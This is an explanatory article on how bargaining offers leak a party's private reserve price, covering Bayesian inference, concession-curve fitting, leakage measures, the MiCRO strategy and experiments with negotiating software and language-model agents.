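# How Offers in Repeated Bargaining Reveal a Private Reserve Price, and How Protocols Can Limit It

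## Reserve prices, repeated bargaining and what counts as a leak

A reserve price is the worst price a party to a negotiation would still accept, meaning the most a buyer would pay or the least a seller would take. Economists also call it a "reservation price" or "reservation value". Bargainers normally keep it private, because an opponent who knew it could push the deal to that price. But they have to act on it to bargain, so anyone watching can begin to work it out. If the same two parties bargain again, each can use what it learned about the other's reserve price last time.

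A party's reserve price usually comes from what it could do instead of making the deal. The Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, on its page *price negotiation*, advises buyers to calculate it from their best alternative to the current deal. For example, a buyer who can get the same machine part elsewhere for 120 has no reason to pay more than 120 here. MIT's Mary Rowe, in *More Terms in Negotiation*, defines the reserve price as the point at which that alternative becomes preferable to continuing to negotiate.

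Suppose the seller of the part would accept as little as 80 and the buyer would pay as much as 120. Any price between these limits leaves both better off than no deal, and this range is called the zone of agreement. A sale at any price creates a total gain of 40, and the price determines only how the two divide it. At 110, the seller gains 30 and the buyer 10. The midpoint, 100, splits the gain equally. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), an experiment in which language models haggle as buyer and seller, uses the midpoint as its reference price. If the buyer's maximum were 70, the zone would be empty and, as Rowe notes, the two would settle only if one of them changed its limit. Neither party knows at the outset whether a zone of agreement exists.

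A session is one negotiation, from first offer to deal or breakdown. A buyer that needs a part every month and will pay at most 120 each time has a persistent reserve price. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* (Devanur, Peres and Sivan, 2014) studies a fully persistent case, in which a fishmonger offers one fresh fish a day to the same buyer, whose private value for a day's fish never changes. Real reserve prices drift as budgets and alternatives change. At the opposite extreme, the buyer's value is a fresh random draw each day from a distribution the seller already knows, so the seller learns nothing about today's value from yesterday's conduct. A leak stays useful for longer when the reserve price is more persistent.

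### Two ways of bargaining

A negotiation's protocol sets who may propose what and when, who sees each proposal, and how the negotiation ends. Under alternating offers, the two sides take turns proposing a price until one accepts or time runs out. *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a widely studied protocol for negotiating software, and people use it too. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites a study of over 25 million such negotiations on eBay's Best Offer platform, where sellers' offers fall and buyers' offers rise over time.

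In the running example, the seller might ask 130, then 115, then 105, while the buyer bids 70, then 90, then 100, which the seller accepts. If the buyer never bids above its maximum, that maximum must be at least 100, and the seller's acceptance puts its own minimum at 100 or below. The buyer's bids also rose by 20 and then by 10, and shrinking steps often mean that a limit is near, though they don't prove it. A party's concession curve is the rule by which its offers move towards its reserve price over the rounds, and a learner is a party that tries to infer the other side's reserve price from such behaviour. A learner has far more offers to work with when software does the bargaining. According to Baarslag and colleagues, people may exchange as few as ten offers in a session, while programs may exchange thousands in under a minute.

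The other form is a posted price, where the seller names a price and the buyer accepts or refuses. The buyer never names a price, so each session yields only a yes or no. If the buyer accepts at 100, its maximum is at least 100. If it refuses, its maximum is below 100, provided the refusal is honest, meaning that the buyer refuses only prices it could not profitably pay.

### Who learns, and when

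Leakage is the reduction in an opponent's uncertainty about a reserve price that comes from watching the bargaining. Unlike plain disclosure, it can occur even when the number itself stays hidden. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) gives the example of Alice, whose software agent is buying health insurance on a budget of $3,000. Cryptography hides the budget from the insurer, but the agent offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950, and the shrinking increases suggest a ceiling close to $3,000.

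Some leakage matters only within the session. If the seller notices in the third round that the buyer's concessions are shrinking, it can adjust its fourth-round price, but that observation is no use after a deal. Other leakage carries over to later sessions. Once the buyer has paid 100, the seller knows that the buyer's maximum is at least 100. This is no use for that sale, but next month the seller can start from 100 and treat every lower bid as a bluff. Baarslag and colleagues distinguish methods that learn about the opponent during a single session from those that learn before it starts, using records of earlier sessions. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for bargaining language models, includes a mode that links sessions and lets an agent carry its cash and beliefs from one to the next.

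It also matters whether the party trying to infer the reserve price is the opponent or an outside observer. An opponent can choose its offers to probe for the price, while an observer can only watch. Rani's observer sees every offer, the time between offers, the number of rounds and the final price, and trains a statistical model on past negotiations to guess the budget. Rani leaves opponents that probe or exploit repeated dealings to later work, so a guarantee against the observer does not automatically hold against an opponent.

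An onlooker can learn a lot from the offers without seeing the replies. *Private Sequential Learning* (Tsitsiklis, Xu and Xu, 2018) analyses a searcher who looks for an unknown number by asking whether it is above or below a series of test values, while an eavesdropper sees the values but not the answers. One example is a firm that tests prices through market surveys while a competitor watches. The quickest search is bisection, which halves the remaining range each time. If a seller uses bisection to choose posted prices, and the buyer's maximum is 30 on a scale from 0 to 100, the seller tries 50, 25, 37.5, 31.25 and so on. The drop from 50 to 25 shows that the buyer refused 50, and the rise to 37.5 shows that it accepted 25. *Optimal query complexity for private sequential learning against eavesdropping* (2019) points out that an eavesdropper who guesses the last price tried will be within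 the searcher's own margin of error. The seller could defeat the eavesdropper by trying evenly spaced prices whatever the answers, but it would then need about 100 prices instead of 7 to find the maximum to within one unit. Either way the seller learns the buyer's maximum, so this method doesn't protect the buyer from the seller.

Information can also leak to the organiser of a market. A platform that carries the messages has access to what an onlooker would see, and some designs give it more. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which both sides tell a mediator their exact limits and the mediator constructs an agreement without passing those limits on. Leakage to the opponent may then be small, but the mediator knows both limits.

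### Measuring the leak

Suppose a buyer's maximum price is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The seller posts a price of 50 and the buyer refuses. How much has the seller learned about that maximum?

The simplest measure is the width of the interval that remains possible, which falls from 100 to 50 after an honest refusal. A second measure counts bits. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) defines leakage as the uncertainty before an observation minus the uncertainty after it. Uncertainty is usually measured by Shannon entropy, which *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) explains as the average number of yes-or-no questions an ideal questioner would need to identify the secret. The entropy is log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits, for 100 equally likely whole numbers and about 5.64 bits for 50, so the refusal leaks exactly one bit.

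Prices away from the middle reveal less on average. A refusal at 90 removes only 0.15 bits of uncertainty, because the seller expected it. An acceptance at 90 would remove 3.3 bits but happens only one time in ten, so the average is 0.47 bits. A yes-or-no answer can remove at most one bit on average.

The remaining two measures assess the learner's guess. The first is the average error, the distance between the estimate and the true figure, which Baarslag and colleagues list among the standard ways to score a model of an opponent. Before the refusal, the best guess is 50, with an average error of 25. The refusal lowers the best guess to 25 and the average error to 12.5. The second measure is the share of guesses that fall within a chosen tolerance of the true figure. With a tolerance of 5 either way, a sensible guess succeeds 10 per cent of the time before the refusal and 20 per cent after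 it.

All this assumes honesty. Suppose instead that half of the buyers with a maximum above 50 refuse anyway, hoping for a better price later. To see what a refusal is now worth, the seller needs Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis and E is the evidence. P(H | E) comes from the posterior, which is the learner's probabilities for the possible reserve prices after it has taken the evidence into account. Let H be "the maximum is above 50", with a starting probability of one half, and let E be a refusal. Half of the buyers with a maximum above 50 refuse, as do all those with a maximum below 50, so three quarters of all buyers refuse. The posterior probability of H is therefore (½ × ½) / ¾, or one third. It would be zero if every refusal were honest.

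| Measure | Before any price | After an honest refusal at 50 | After a refusal at 50, if half of those above 50 also refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the possible interval | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Uncertainty, to the nearest whole unit | 6.64 bits | 5.64 bits | 6.56 bits |
| Average error of the best guess | 25 | 12.5 | 22.9 |
| Best chance of a guess within 5 | 10% | 20% | 13.3% |

The bluffing has cut the leak from one bit to less than a tenth of a bit. The interval measure shows no leak, which overstates the buyer's privacy, since the seller has still learned a little.

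The number of bits can also overstate how much a leak helps the seller. If the seller discovers that the buyer's maximum is a multiple of ten, the candidates drop from 100 to 10 and the leak is 3.3 bits, yet the average error of the best guess is still 25. For a seller setting a price, the error in money is probably the more useful measure, but its direction also matters, because overestimating the buyer's maximum may lose the sale, while underestimating it gives up some margin.

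Researchers choose a measure according to what they want to protect. Tsitsiklis and colleagues use the tolerance measure and say that a search has privacy level L if the eavesdropper's chance of guessing within the chosen error is at most 1/L. Rani's tolerance is 5 per cent of the range of possible budgets, or $300 on budgets between $2,000 and $8,000. Always guessing the middle succeeds about 10 per cent of the time, while models trained on the offers succeed 82 to 83 per cent of the time. But the buyers in Rani's simulation follow a formula whose offers reach the reserve price exactly if the session runs its full length, so their reserve prices are easier to infer than that of a bargainer who stops short. Zhang and colleagues ask each language model to estimate the other side's reserve price, and measure the error in the estimate.

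### Promises and equilibrium

Whether a refusal is honest depends on what the buyer expects to happen next. Devanur and colleagues show this with a fishmonger who sells to the same buyer on two days. With their numbers rescaled to run from 0 to 100, suppose the seller posts 50 on the first day, then stays at 50 if the buyer accepts and drops to 25 if the buyer refuses. A buyer who values a fish at 60 gains 20 by buying on both days, but 35 by refusing on the first day and buying at 25 on the second. Refusing on the first day is better for every buyer with a value below 75.

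A commitment, meaning a binding promise about future behaviour, would change that. If the seller committed to charging 50 on both days, the buyer at 60 would have no reason to wait and would answer honestly.

Where no such promise is possible, the standard tool for predicting play is perfect Bayesian equilibrium. It requires each side's strategy to be its best one at every point, given its beliefs and the other side's strategy. It also requires each side to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule from the play so far. The fishmonger who takes a refusal at 50 to mean that the buyer's value is below 50 breaks the second requirement, because buyers with values up to 75 also refuse.

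### Bargaining by software

These questions now matter in practice because people delegate bargaining to software. An agent that represents a buyer needs the buyer's limit to decide when to accept an offer and when to walk away. Erdogan and colleagues imagine a user who hopes to pay $500 for a product but would pay up to $1,000. The buyer's agent needs the $1,000 figure, and the seller's agent would profit from learning it.

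Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, ran a small market of this kind among its own staff in December 2025. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each received a budget of $100. Claude asked them what they wanted to sell and for how much, and what they wanted to buy and how much they would pay. Their answers went into the instructions for each person's agent. The agents then posted listings and haggled over the company's Slack channels, with no human approval at any stage. In the run whose trades the staff honoured, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

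The agents therefore carried price limits into open conversation, and at least one stated its limit outright. An agent looking for a bicycle announced in its first post that it had "up to $100" to spend. Another agent offered a folding bike at around $75 rather than asking for the full amount, and they settled on $65. Every participant had started with $100, so the budget was hardly secret, but the post also revealed that the agent was willing to spend all of it on a bicycle. One friendly exchange is weak evidence of what a determined opponent would do with such a remark. Anthropic did not set out to make the market adversarial, but it warns that in less friendly markets people may manipulate agents into revealing information they should keep private. Commercial bargaining also tends to involve the same parties repeatedly. For example, Erdogan and colleagues note that Walmart already uses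 automated negotiation with its suppliers.

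## How an opponent infers a reserve price from offers

A learner can infer something about the other side's reserve price without knowing how that side chooses its offers. It only has to assume that nobody proposes or accepts a deal that is worse for them than no deal. Methods that assume more about behaviour give more precise estimates, but those estimates are misleading when the assumptions are wrong.

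### Ruling prices out

Each bid sets a floor under the buyer's maximum, and each ask sets a ceiling on the seller's minimum. An opponent learns the opposite bound only if a party walks away. A seller that walks away from a bid of 90 has a minimum of at least 90, but one that makes a counteroffer may just be holding out for more.

These bounds can be very loose. *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?* (Freyberger and Larsen, 2024) applies this reasoning to 12,012 eBay negotiations over 36 products, where each side could make at most three offers. When no deal followed, the buyer's highest bid averaged 64 per cent of the list price and the seller's lowest ask 98 per cent, so the seller's offers revealed little more about its reserve price than the list price already had.

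Freyberger and Larsen also estimate how often a zone of agreement existed, meaning that the buyer valued the item more than the seller did. For one popular phone, 27.6 per cent of negotiations ended in a deal, so the weakest assumptions put the share with a zone of agreement anywhere between 27.6 and 100 per cent. Their preferred, moderately strong assumptions raise the lower bound to 50.8 per cent. A stricter assumption, that a higher first offer never goes with a lower value, sometimes produces a lower bound above the upper one, so it must be false in those cases. It may fail because the bargainers can see something the researcher can't, such as a scratched screen, that lowers both sides' values. A looser version, in which higher offers only tend to go with higher values, avoids the contradiction. The estimates also agree with separate data on the secret prices at which some sellers tell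 eBay to accept or decline bids automatically.

If the buyer answers honestly, a seller can use bisection to set posted prices that narrow the range containing the buyer's reserve price from both ends. Suppose the monthly buyer of the machine part has the same maximum of 120 every month, and the seller knows only that it lies between 0 and 200.

| Month | Posted price | Answer | Range that remains | Width |
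|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | accepts | 100 to 200 | 100 |
| 2 | 150 | refuses | 100 to 150 | 50 |
| 3 | 125 | refuses | 100 to 125 | 25 |
| 4 | 112.50 | accepts | 112.50 to 125 | 12.50 |
| 5 | 118.75 | accepts | 118.75 to 125 | 6.25 |
| 6 | 121.88 | refuses | 118.75 to 121.88 | 3.13 |
| 7 | 120.31 | refuses | 118.75 to 120.31 | 1.56 |

After n answers the range is 200 / 2ⁿ wide, so doubling the starting range adds only one month to the search. To get this information, the seller went without a sale in four of the seven months.

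### Weighing an offer with Bayes' rule

An ask of 117 proves only that the seller's minimum is 117 or less. A buyer who knows how sellers in the trade usually set their asks can infer more. *Bayesian learning in negotiation* (Zeng and Sycara, 1998) gives an example in which a buyer thinks a supplier's minimum is either 100 or 90, with equal probability. Suppliers in this trade typically ask 17 per cent above their minimum. A supplier with a minimum of 100 would therefore typically ask 117, and the example assigns this ask a probability of 0.30. A supplier with a minimum of 90 would typically ask about 105, so the example assigns only a 0.05 probability to it asking 117.

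The supplier asks 117. By Bayes' rule,

P(minimum is 100 | ask of 117) = (0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.15 / 0.175 = 85.7%

which leaves 14.3 per cent for a minimum of 90. The buyer's policy is to propose its own estimate of the supplier's minimum, averaged over the two possibilities. Before the ask, it would have proposed 95. Now it proposes 0.857 × 100 + 0.143 × 90, or 98.57.

In this case the leak helps the supplier. If its minimum is 100, the new proposal is closer to acceptable but still too low. If its minimum is 90, it would have taken 95 and now gets 98.57, so it gains by asking 117. If it had asked 105 instead, and the two likelihoods were reversed, the buyer would have proposed only 91.43. The buyer's uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.59 bits whichever minimum is true, so when the supplier is bluffing, the buyer becomes more confident in the wrong minimum.

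The bluff works only while it is uncommon. If suppliers with a minimum of 90 asked 117 as often as those with a minimum of 100, the ask would carry no information and the buyer would go back to proposing 95. The 0.05 is in effect an estimate of how often suppliers bluff, and the buyer's conclusion depends on its accuracy.

A buyer can also easily count the same evidence twice. The ask of 117 is six times as likely from a supplier with a minimum of 100, so it moves the odds from even to 6 to 1. A second independent signal of the same strength would move them to 36 to 1, a probability of 97.3 per cent. But successive asks from one supplier are rarely independent, because a supplier that opens high out of habit will probably ask high again. Zeng and Sycara suggest updating the 17 per cent figure as well, since the margin may shrink as a session goes on. Outside news, such as word of a glut,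 may also lead the buyer to lower its estimate of the supplier's minimum without a new offer.

Baarslag and colleagues describe this method as the oldest and most popular way to estimate a reserve price. It extends easily to more than two possible prices. In a simulation by Zeng and Sycara, for example, the buyer assigned a probability to every whole-number price from 0 to 100.

### Fitting a concession curve

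A learner can also use the path of the offers. Negotiating software often follows a formula in which the offers move from an opening price to the reserve price as a deadline approaches. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) credits this family of formulas to Faratin and colleagues. In the version that Yu, Ren and Zhang (2013), in *An adaptive bilateral negotiation model based on Bayesian learning*, use, the offer at time t is

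offer(t) = p₀ + (R − p₀) × (t / T)^β

where p₀ is the opening price, R the reserve price, T the deadline and β a number that sets the shape. If β is 1, the offers move in equal steps. If β is above 1, the party holds firm and concedes late, a style that negotiation researchers call "Boulware". If β is below 1, it concedes early, and they call it a "conceder". A buyer that opens at 70, has a maximum of 120 and faces a deadline at round 10 would bid as follows.

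| Round | β = 0.5 (concedes early) | β = 1 (equal steps) | β = 2 (concedes late) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 92.4 | 80 | 72 |
| 5 | 105.4 | 95 | 82.5 |
| 8 | 114.7 | 110 | 102 |
| 10 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

Because R is part of the formula, every bid after the first depends on it. The learner can estimate R by regression, trying different values of the unknowns and keeping those whose predicted offers come closest to the real ones. Hou's method in *Modelling Agents Behaviour in Automated Negotiation* predicts an opponent's deadline and reserve price this way, using only its offers so far. According to Baarslag and colleagues, the regression also has to determine whether the opponent is reacting to time, to the other side's behaviour or to a resource that is running out. Regressions of this kind usually start from a guess and improve it in small steps, so they can settle on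 a fit that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. The usual remedy is to start from several different guesses.

A more basic difficulty is that the offers may not be enough to separate the reserve price from the deadline. Suppose a seller asks 130, 125, 120 and 115, starting in round 0. If the asks keep falling at this rate until the deadline, the reserve price is 80 for a deadline of round 10 and 30 for a deadline of round 20. For any β, offers made before the deadline determine only β and the ratio (R − p₀) / T^β, and many pairs of R and T share the same ratio. A learner can work out the reserve price if it knows the deadline, perhaps because the protocol sets it publicly. Otherwise, it needs some other information.

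Yu and colleagues try to estimate the two together. Their buyer draws a rectangle with possible deadlines along one side and possible reserve prices along the other, and divides it into cells. In each round it picks a random point in every cell and treats that point as the seller's true deadline and minimum. It then finds the concession curve that runs from the seller's opening price to that point and best matches the asks so far. Taking logarithms makes this easy, because the formula becomes a straight line through the origin with slope β:

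ln[(p₀ − offer) / (p₀ − R)] = β × ln(t / T)

For each cell, the buyer next calculates the correlation between the asks on the fitted curve and the seller's real asks. It uses that correlation as the likelihood in Bayes' rule, so cells whose curves resemble the real asks gain probability. The buyer drops a cell once its deadline has passed.

This can reveal little early on, as with the seller that asks 130, 125, 120 and 115. A minimum of 80 with a deadline at round 10 gives a correlation of exactly 1, and so does a minimum of 30 with a deadline at round 20. A minimum of 100 with a deadline at round 10 fits less well. The best curve that reaches 100 at round 10 has a β of 0.72 and predicts asks of 124.29, 120.59 and 117.40 after the opening, so it misses the last ask by 2.40. But the correlation is still 0.999, because correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together and largely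 ignores the size of the gap between them. A likelihood based on the size of the misses would separate 80 from 100 better, but it still couldn't separate 80 from 30.

In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, the learning buyer got lower prices. In one run, a seller with a minimum of 17.82 sold at 22.34, against 48.57 when the buyer didn't learn. However, the sellers followed the same formula that the buyer was fitting, so the test strongly favoured the buyer. The buyer also did better on average when its rectangle never contained the seller's true deadline and minimum, though the improvement was smaller. Some of the gain may therefore come from the buyer conceding more cautiously, regardless of how well it estimates the minimum.

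Alice's insurance offers from Rani's example can be worked by hand. They were 2,600, 2,850 and 2,950, so the steps are 250 and 100, and the second is 0.4 times the first. If each step continues to be 0.4 times the one before, the next steps are 40, 16, 6.4 and so on. This is a geometric series, and the remaining steps add up to

100 × 0.4 / (1 − 0.4) = 66.67

The offers would therefore level off near 3,017. Alice's true budget is 3,000, so the estimate is about half a per cent too high.

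That accuracy is partly luck. If the third offer had been 2,970 instead of 2,950, the same calculation would have given 3,081, so a change of 20 in one offer moves the estimate by 64. The choice of curve matters even more. The three offers also fit the deadline formula perfectly, with a β of about 0.49 if the opening offer counts as time 0. That curve keeps rising until the deadline instead of leveling off, so it gives a budget of 3,026 if the deadline is at time 3 and 3,364 if it is at time 10. The learner can't tell from three offers which curve to use, because both curves pass through all of them.

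Real bargainers may not follow either curve. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) fits curves to language models' offers, separately for buyers and sellers, with parameters for the pace of concession, its span and the round in which it is fastest. It points out that a negotiator's own idea of its limit may differ from the limit in its instructions. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* observes that methods which adapt to an opponent generally assume a fixed reserve price. If the reserve price changes during the session, the curve has no single end point.

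### Learning from earlier sessions

A learner can use records of many bargainers' past sessions to learn how reserve prices generally affect offers. It can also use records of one party's past sessions to narrow down that party's reserve price.

Zeng and Sycara suggest that an agent could learn figures like the 0.30 and 0.05 in the supplier example by negotiating repeatedly with the same opponent. But linking offers to reserve prices requires knowing some reserve prices, and Zeng and Sycara also note that an agent can't know its opponent's exact reserve price even after a deal. Rani's models could learn from budgets only because a simulation had generated them. Few real learners have such data, although a platform that stores its users' secret price limits comes close.

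If a party's reserve price stays the same between sessions, the opponent's posterior from one session becomes its prior for the next, and hard bounds accumulate. A buyer that paid 112 in February and walked away from 130 in March without bluffing has a maximum between 112 and 130.

Repeated offers are less useful for telling whether a buyer stops at its limit or out of habit. A buyer that stops bidding at 100 every month may have a maximum of 100, or it may have a maximum of 120 and a habit of stopping a sixth below its maximum. Both would leave the same record, however long it ran. To tell them apart, the seller has to change something, for example by posting a price of 110 and seeing whether the buyer takes it.

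A reserve price that varies over time is a particular problem for the halving method. If the buyer's budget is short in the first month and it refuses 100, the seller never tries a price above 100 again. The buyer accepts every later offer, and the search closes in on 100, although the buyer's normal maximum is 120. Baarslag and colleagues describe a more robust approach by Saha and Sen, for a seller that posts one price per session. The seller first finds prices that the buyer always accepts and prices that it always refuses. It then tries several prices in between, often enough to estimate how frequently the buyer accepts each one, and fits a smooth curve to the results. The seller can use this curve to choose the price with the highest expected profit, without assuming a single sharp limit. This approach needs many more sessions than halving. The survey also describes a remedy used by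 Lau and colleagues, who give recent sessions more weight in case the opponent's strategy has changed.

### Timing, shape, size and convergence

An opponent can also infer a negotiator's reserve price from its conduct. Rani separates four channels: timing, the shape of the concession path, the size of the concessions, and convergence, which covers how many rounds the offers take to settle and how they settle.

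The buyer with a maximum of 120 may answer an ask of 140 within a minute but take an hour over one of 118, because someone has to check the budget. It may raise its bids in equal steps, or its raises may shrink, say from 10 to 2, as it nears its limit. Its bids may then stay just below 120 for several rounds.

A learner that treated shape, size, convergence and timing as four independent clues would be overconfident, because the first three summarize the same list of offers and overlap heavily. Timing adds separate information, since two buyers could send identical bids after different delays.

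A buyer that keeps one channel from revealing its maximum often still reveals it through another. Suppose the buyer raises its bid by exactly 10 every time, whatever its maximum, and replies at fixed intervals. The timing of its bids and the size and pattern of its raises then reveal nothing about the maximum. But the buyer still has to stop before it exceeds that maximum. If it stops at 120, a seller that sees no bid of 130 can infer that the maximum is between 120 and 130.

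### Offers that do not depend on the reserve price

Every method that goes beyond hard bounds relies on a link between the reserve price and the rule that produces the offers. If every possible reserve price would have produced the observed offers with the same probability, the likelihoods in Bayes' rule cancel and the posterior equals the starting probabilities, however much computing power the opponent has.

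The deadline formula is among those that reveal the most about a reserve price. Suppose two buyers open at 70 and raise their offers in equal steps until a deadline at round 10, one with a maximum of 120 and the other with a maximum of 90. Their first raises are 5 and 2, so a seller that knows the rule can tell them apart after one concession.

People often bargain in a way that reveals less about their reserve price. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, a study of haggling on eBay, finds that both sides like to make and accept offers that split the difference between the two most recent ones. If the seller has asked 120 and the buyer has bid 80, a buyer who splits the difference bids 100, whether their maximum is 105 or 150. Because such bids depend on the seller's last ask, a concession curve fitted to them would partly reflect that ask rather than the buyer's maximum.

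A negotiating strategy called MiCRO (Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers) provides a cleaner test. *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains* (2022) introduced it, and *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) sets out its rules. Before the session, the agent lists every possible offer from best to worst for itself. On its turn, it proposes the next offer on the list if it has made no more different offers than its opponent. Otherwise it repeats one of its earlier offers, chosen at random. It accepts any offer that is at least as good for it as the worst one it is currently willing to propose. The agent uses its reserve price only as a limit. If the next offer on the list would be worse for it than no deal, it repeats an old one instead, and it never accepts anything worse than no deal.

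Suppose the permitted prices run from 70 to 130 in steps of 5, and both sides use MiCRO. The seller opens at 130 and the buyer replies with 70, then they offer 125 and 75, 120 and 80, and so on. When the seller reaches 100, the buyer's next bid would also be 100, so the buyer accepts. The seller has learned that the buyer's maximum is at least 100, which any sale at that price would have revealed. The seller learns nothing else from the bids, since a buyer with a maximum of 100 and one with a maximum of 500 would have made the same ones.

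This doesn't seem to have made MiCRO a weak negotiator. In the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, a yearly contest for negotiating software, it finished ninth of 19 in 2022 and second of 15 in 2023. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues report that a later game-theoretic analysis ranked it best among the 2022 entrants. They also say that its creators did not intend MiCRO for practical use and took its success as a sign that the competition's traditional test cases may be too simple. The contest scores agents on the deals they get and doesn't measure how well they hide a reserve price.

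MiCRO's offers reveal much more when the agent reaches its limit. If the buyer's maximum is 90, it bids 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90. The seller's sixth ask, 105, then allows the buyer to make a new bid, but the next one on its list is 95, so it repeats an old bid. A seller that knows the buyer uses MiCRO can immediately infer that the maximum is at least 90 but below 95, while one that doesn't might mistake the repetition for stubbornness. If the seller also uses MiCRO, it won't concede further until it sees a new bid, so the session fails. If the seller's minimum is 80, it fails even though any price from 80 to 90 would have suited both.

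An opponent can also push the agent to that point on purpose, because MiCRO counts the other side's new offers regardless of their value. Suppose the permitted prices run up to 200 and the buyer's maximum is 120. The seller opens at 200 and comes down by 5 at a time. Its eleventh ask is 150, and the buyer's eleventh bid is 120. When the seller then asks 145, the buyer repeats its bid. The seller learns that the maximum is at least 120 and below 125, without ever having asked a price the buyer could accept. If the permitted prices had stopped at 130, the seller would have reached 100 by its seventh ask, and the buyer would have accepted. How much MiCRO reveals therefore depends partly on the price range the protocol allows.

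## What a learned reserve price is worth

A seller that has learned a buyer's maximum can use it in two ways, which Erdogan and colleagues call value discovery and value capture. In value discovery, the seller lowers its price far enough to make a sale it would otherwise have lost, which creates a gain that the two sides can share. In value capture, the seller raises its price when the buyer would have paid more, which moves part of an existing gain from the buyer to the seller. Attempting this can also wreck the deal.

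### One offer, take it or leave it

Suppose the seller of the machine part names one price and leaves for good if the buyer refuses. The buyer has nothing to gain from bluffing, so it accepts any price up to its maximum. The seller's minimum is 80, and it knows only that the buyer's maximum is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 200. At a price p between 80 and 200, the buyer accepts with probability (200 − p) / 200 and the seller gains p − 80, so the seller's average gain is

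(p − 80) × (200 − p) / 200

The seller's average gain is highest at a price of 140, halfway between 80 and 200. The buyer accepts that price 30 per cent of the time, so the seller gains 60 × 0.3, or 18, on average. A seller that knew the buyer's maximum would charge that amount whenever it was above 80, which happens 60 per cent of the time. It would gain an average of 60 per sale and 36 overall, twice as much as a seller that didn't know the maximum.

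Half of the extra 18 comes from discovery, which makes new sales possible, and half from capture, which moves gains from the buyer to the seller. A buyer with a maximum of 120 refuses the uninformed seller's price of 140. The informed seller charges 120 and gains 40, and the buyer is no worse off. A buyer with a maximum of 180 would have paid the uninformed seller 140 and kept a gain of 40. The informed seller charges 180 and takes that 40.

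Partial knowledge has a less obvious effect.

| What the seller knows | Price it asks | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the range, 0 to 200 | 140 | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| Whether the maximum is above 100 | 140 if so, otherwise 90 | 18.5 | 9.25 | 27.75 |
| Whether the maximum is above 140 | 140 if so, otherwise 110 | 22.5 | 11.25 | 33.75 |
| The exact maximum | The maximum, if above 80 | 36 | 0 | 36 |

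Learning whether the maximum is above 100 removes a full bit of uncertainty but is worth only 0.5 to the seller, which still asks 140 when the maximum is above 100, the case that matters most to its profit. Learning whether the maximum is above 140 removes 0.88 bits on average and is worth 4.5. It also benefits buyers, because those with a maximum between 110 and 140 now get a price they can accept and nobody pays more than before. Buyers as a group lose only when the seller learns enough to charge those with the highest maximums more than 140. But a buyer with a maximum of 180 would like to pass for one with a maximum of 130 and pay 110, so the seller can't expect to get this information just by asking.

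### When only one side learns

In most bargaining, each side can reply to the other's offers, and both may be learning. Zeng and Sycara simulated this in 1998 with pairs of programs that took turns proposing whole-number prices from 0 to 100. For each of 500 runs, they drew the supplier's minimum at random from 0 to 49 and the buyer's maximum from 50 to 100, so a zone of agreement always existed. The experiment mostly concerned how the two sides divided it.

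A program that didn't learn changed its last offer by 1.5 per cent each time, or by one unit if that was more, and accepted any price within its own limit. A learning program used Bayes' rule to update its estimate of the other side's reserve price after each proposal. It then proposed a price between that estimate and its own limit. No learning carried over from one run to the next.

Zeng and Sycara scored each deal by its joint utility, which is the supplier's share of the total gain multiplied by the buyer's share:

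(price − supplier's minimum) × (buyer's maximum − price) / (buyer's maximum − supplier's minimum)²

An equal split gets the highest possible score, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The last column of the table converts each condition's average score into shares, as if every deal in that condition had split the gain in the same proportions.

| Who learns | Average joint utility | Average number of proposals | Larger share, if every split were the same |
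|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.22 | 24 | 67% |
| Neither | 0.18 | 34 | 76% |
| Only the buyer | 0.15 | 28 | 82% |

The joint score was lowest when only the buyer learned, even though the buyer did consistently better than when both sides learned. This is possible because the score falls whenever the price moves away from the midpoint, whichever side benefits. Zeng and Sycara suspect that the buyer formed a good estimate of the supplier's minimum and took advantage of a supplier that could not do the same. When neither side learned, the deals were also uneven, but they did not consistently favour either side. The total gain is the same at any price in the zone, so the low score for one-sided learning reflects the buyer's larger share of the gain, not lost trade. Sessions in which only the buyer learned were also six proposals shorter than those in which neither side learned.

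The simulation is weaker evidence about the value of knowledge than it appears. In Zeng and Sycara's example, a supplier that doesn't learn opens at 100. If it always opens there and then cuts its price by a fixed percentage, its asks are the same whatever its minimum, until it gets close to that minimum. The buyer could learn little from them beyond an upper limit on the minimum, so some of its advantage may have come from the way it bid. The published formula for the learners' offers is also puzzling, because it gives a weight of 0.10 to the estimate of the opponent's limit and 0.90 to the learner's own limit. A supplier with a minimum of 20 that believed the buyer would pay 100 would then open at 28, and almost any buyer would accept at once. The average of 24 proposals per negotiation suggests that the program used the weights the other way round.

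### Giving language models the other side's limit

Erdogan and colleagues put the other side's reserve price in an agent's instructions, so their bargaining experiment does not depend on how well the agent infers it. The experiment uses 15 pairs of reserve prices, each consisting of a seller's cost and a buyer's value. Every pair has a zone of agreement, which is thin (up to 15 wide) in five pairs, medium (15 to 35) in five and large (over 35) in five. Two copies of the same language model play each pair twice, once with the seller moving first and once with the buyer moving first. They may exchange two, four or six messages, and the last message can only accept or reject.

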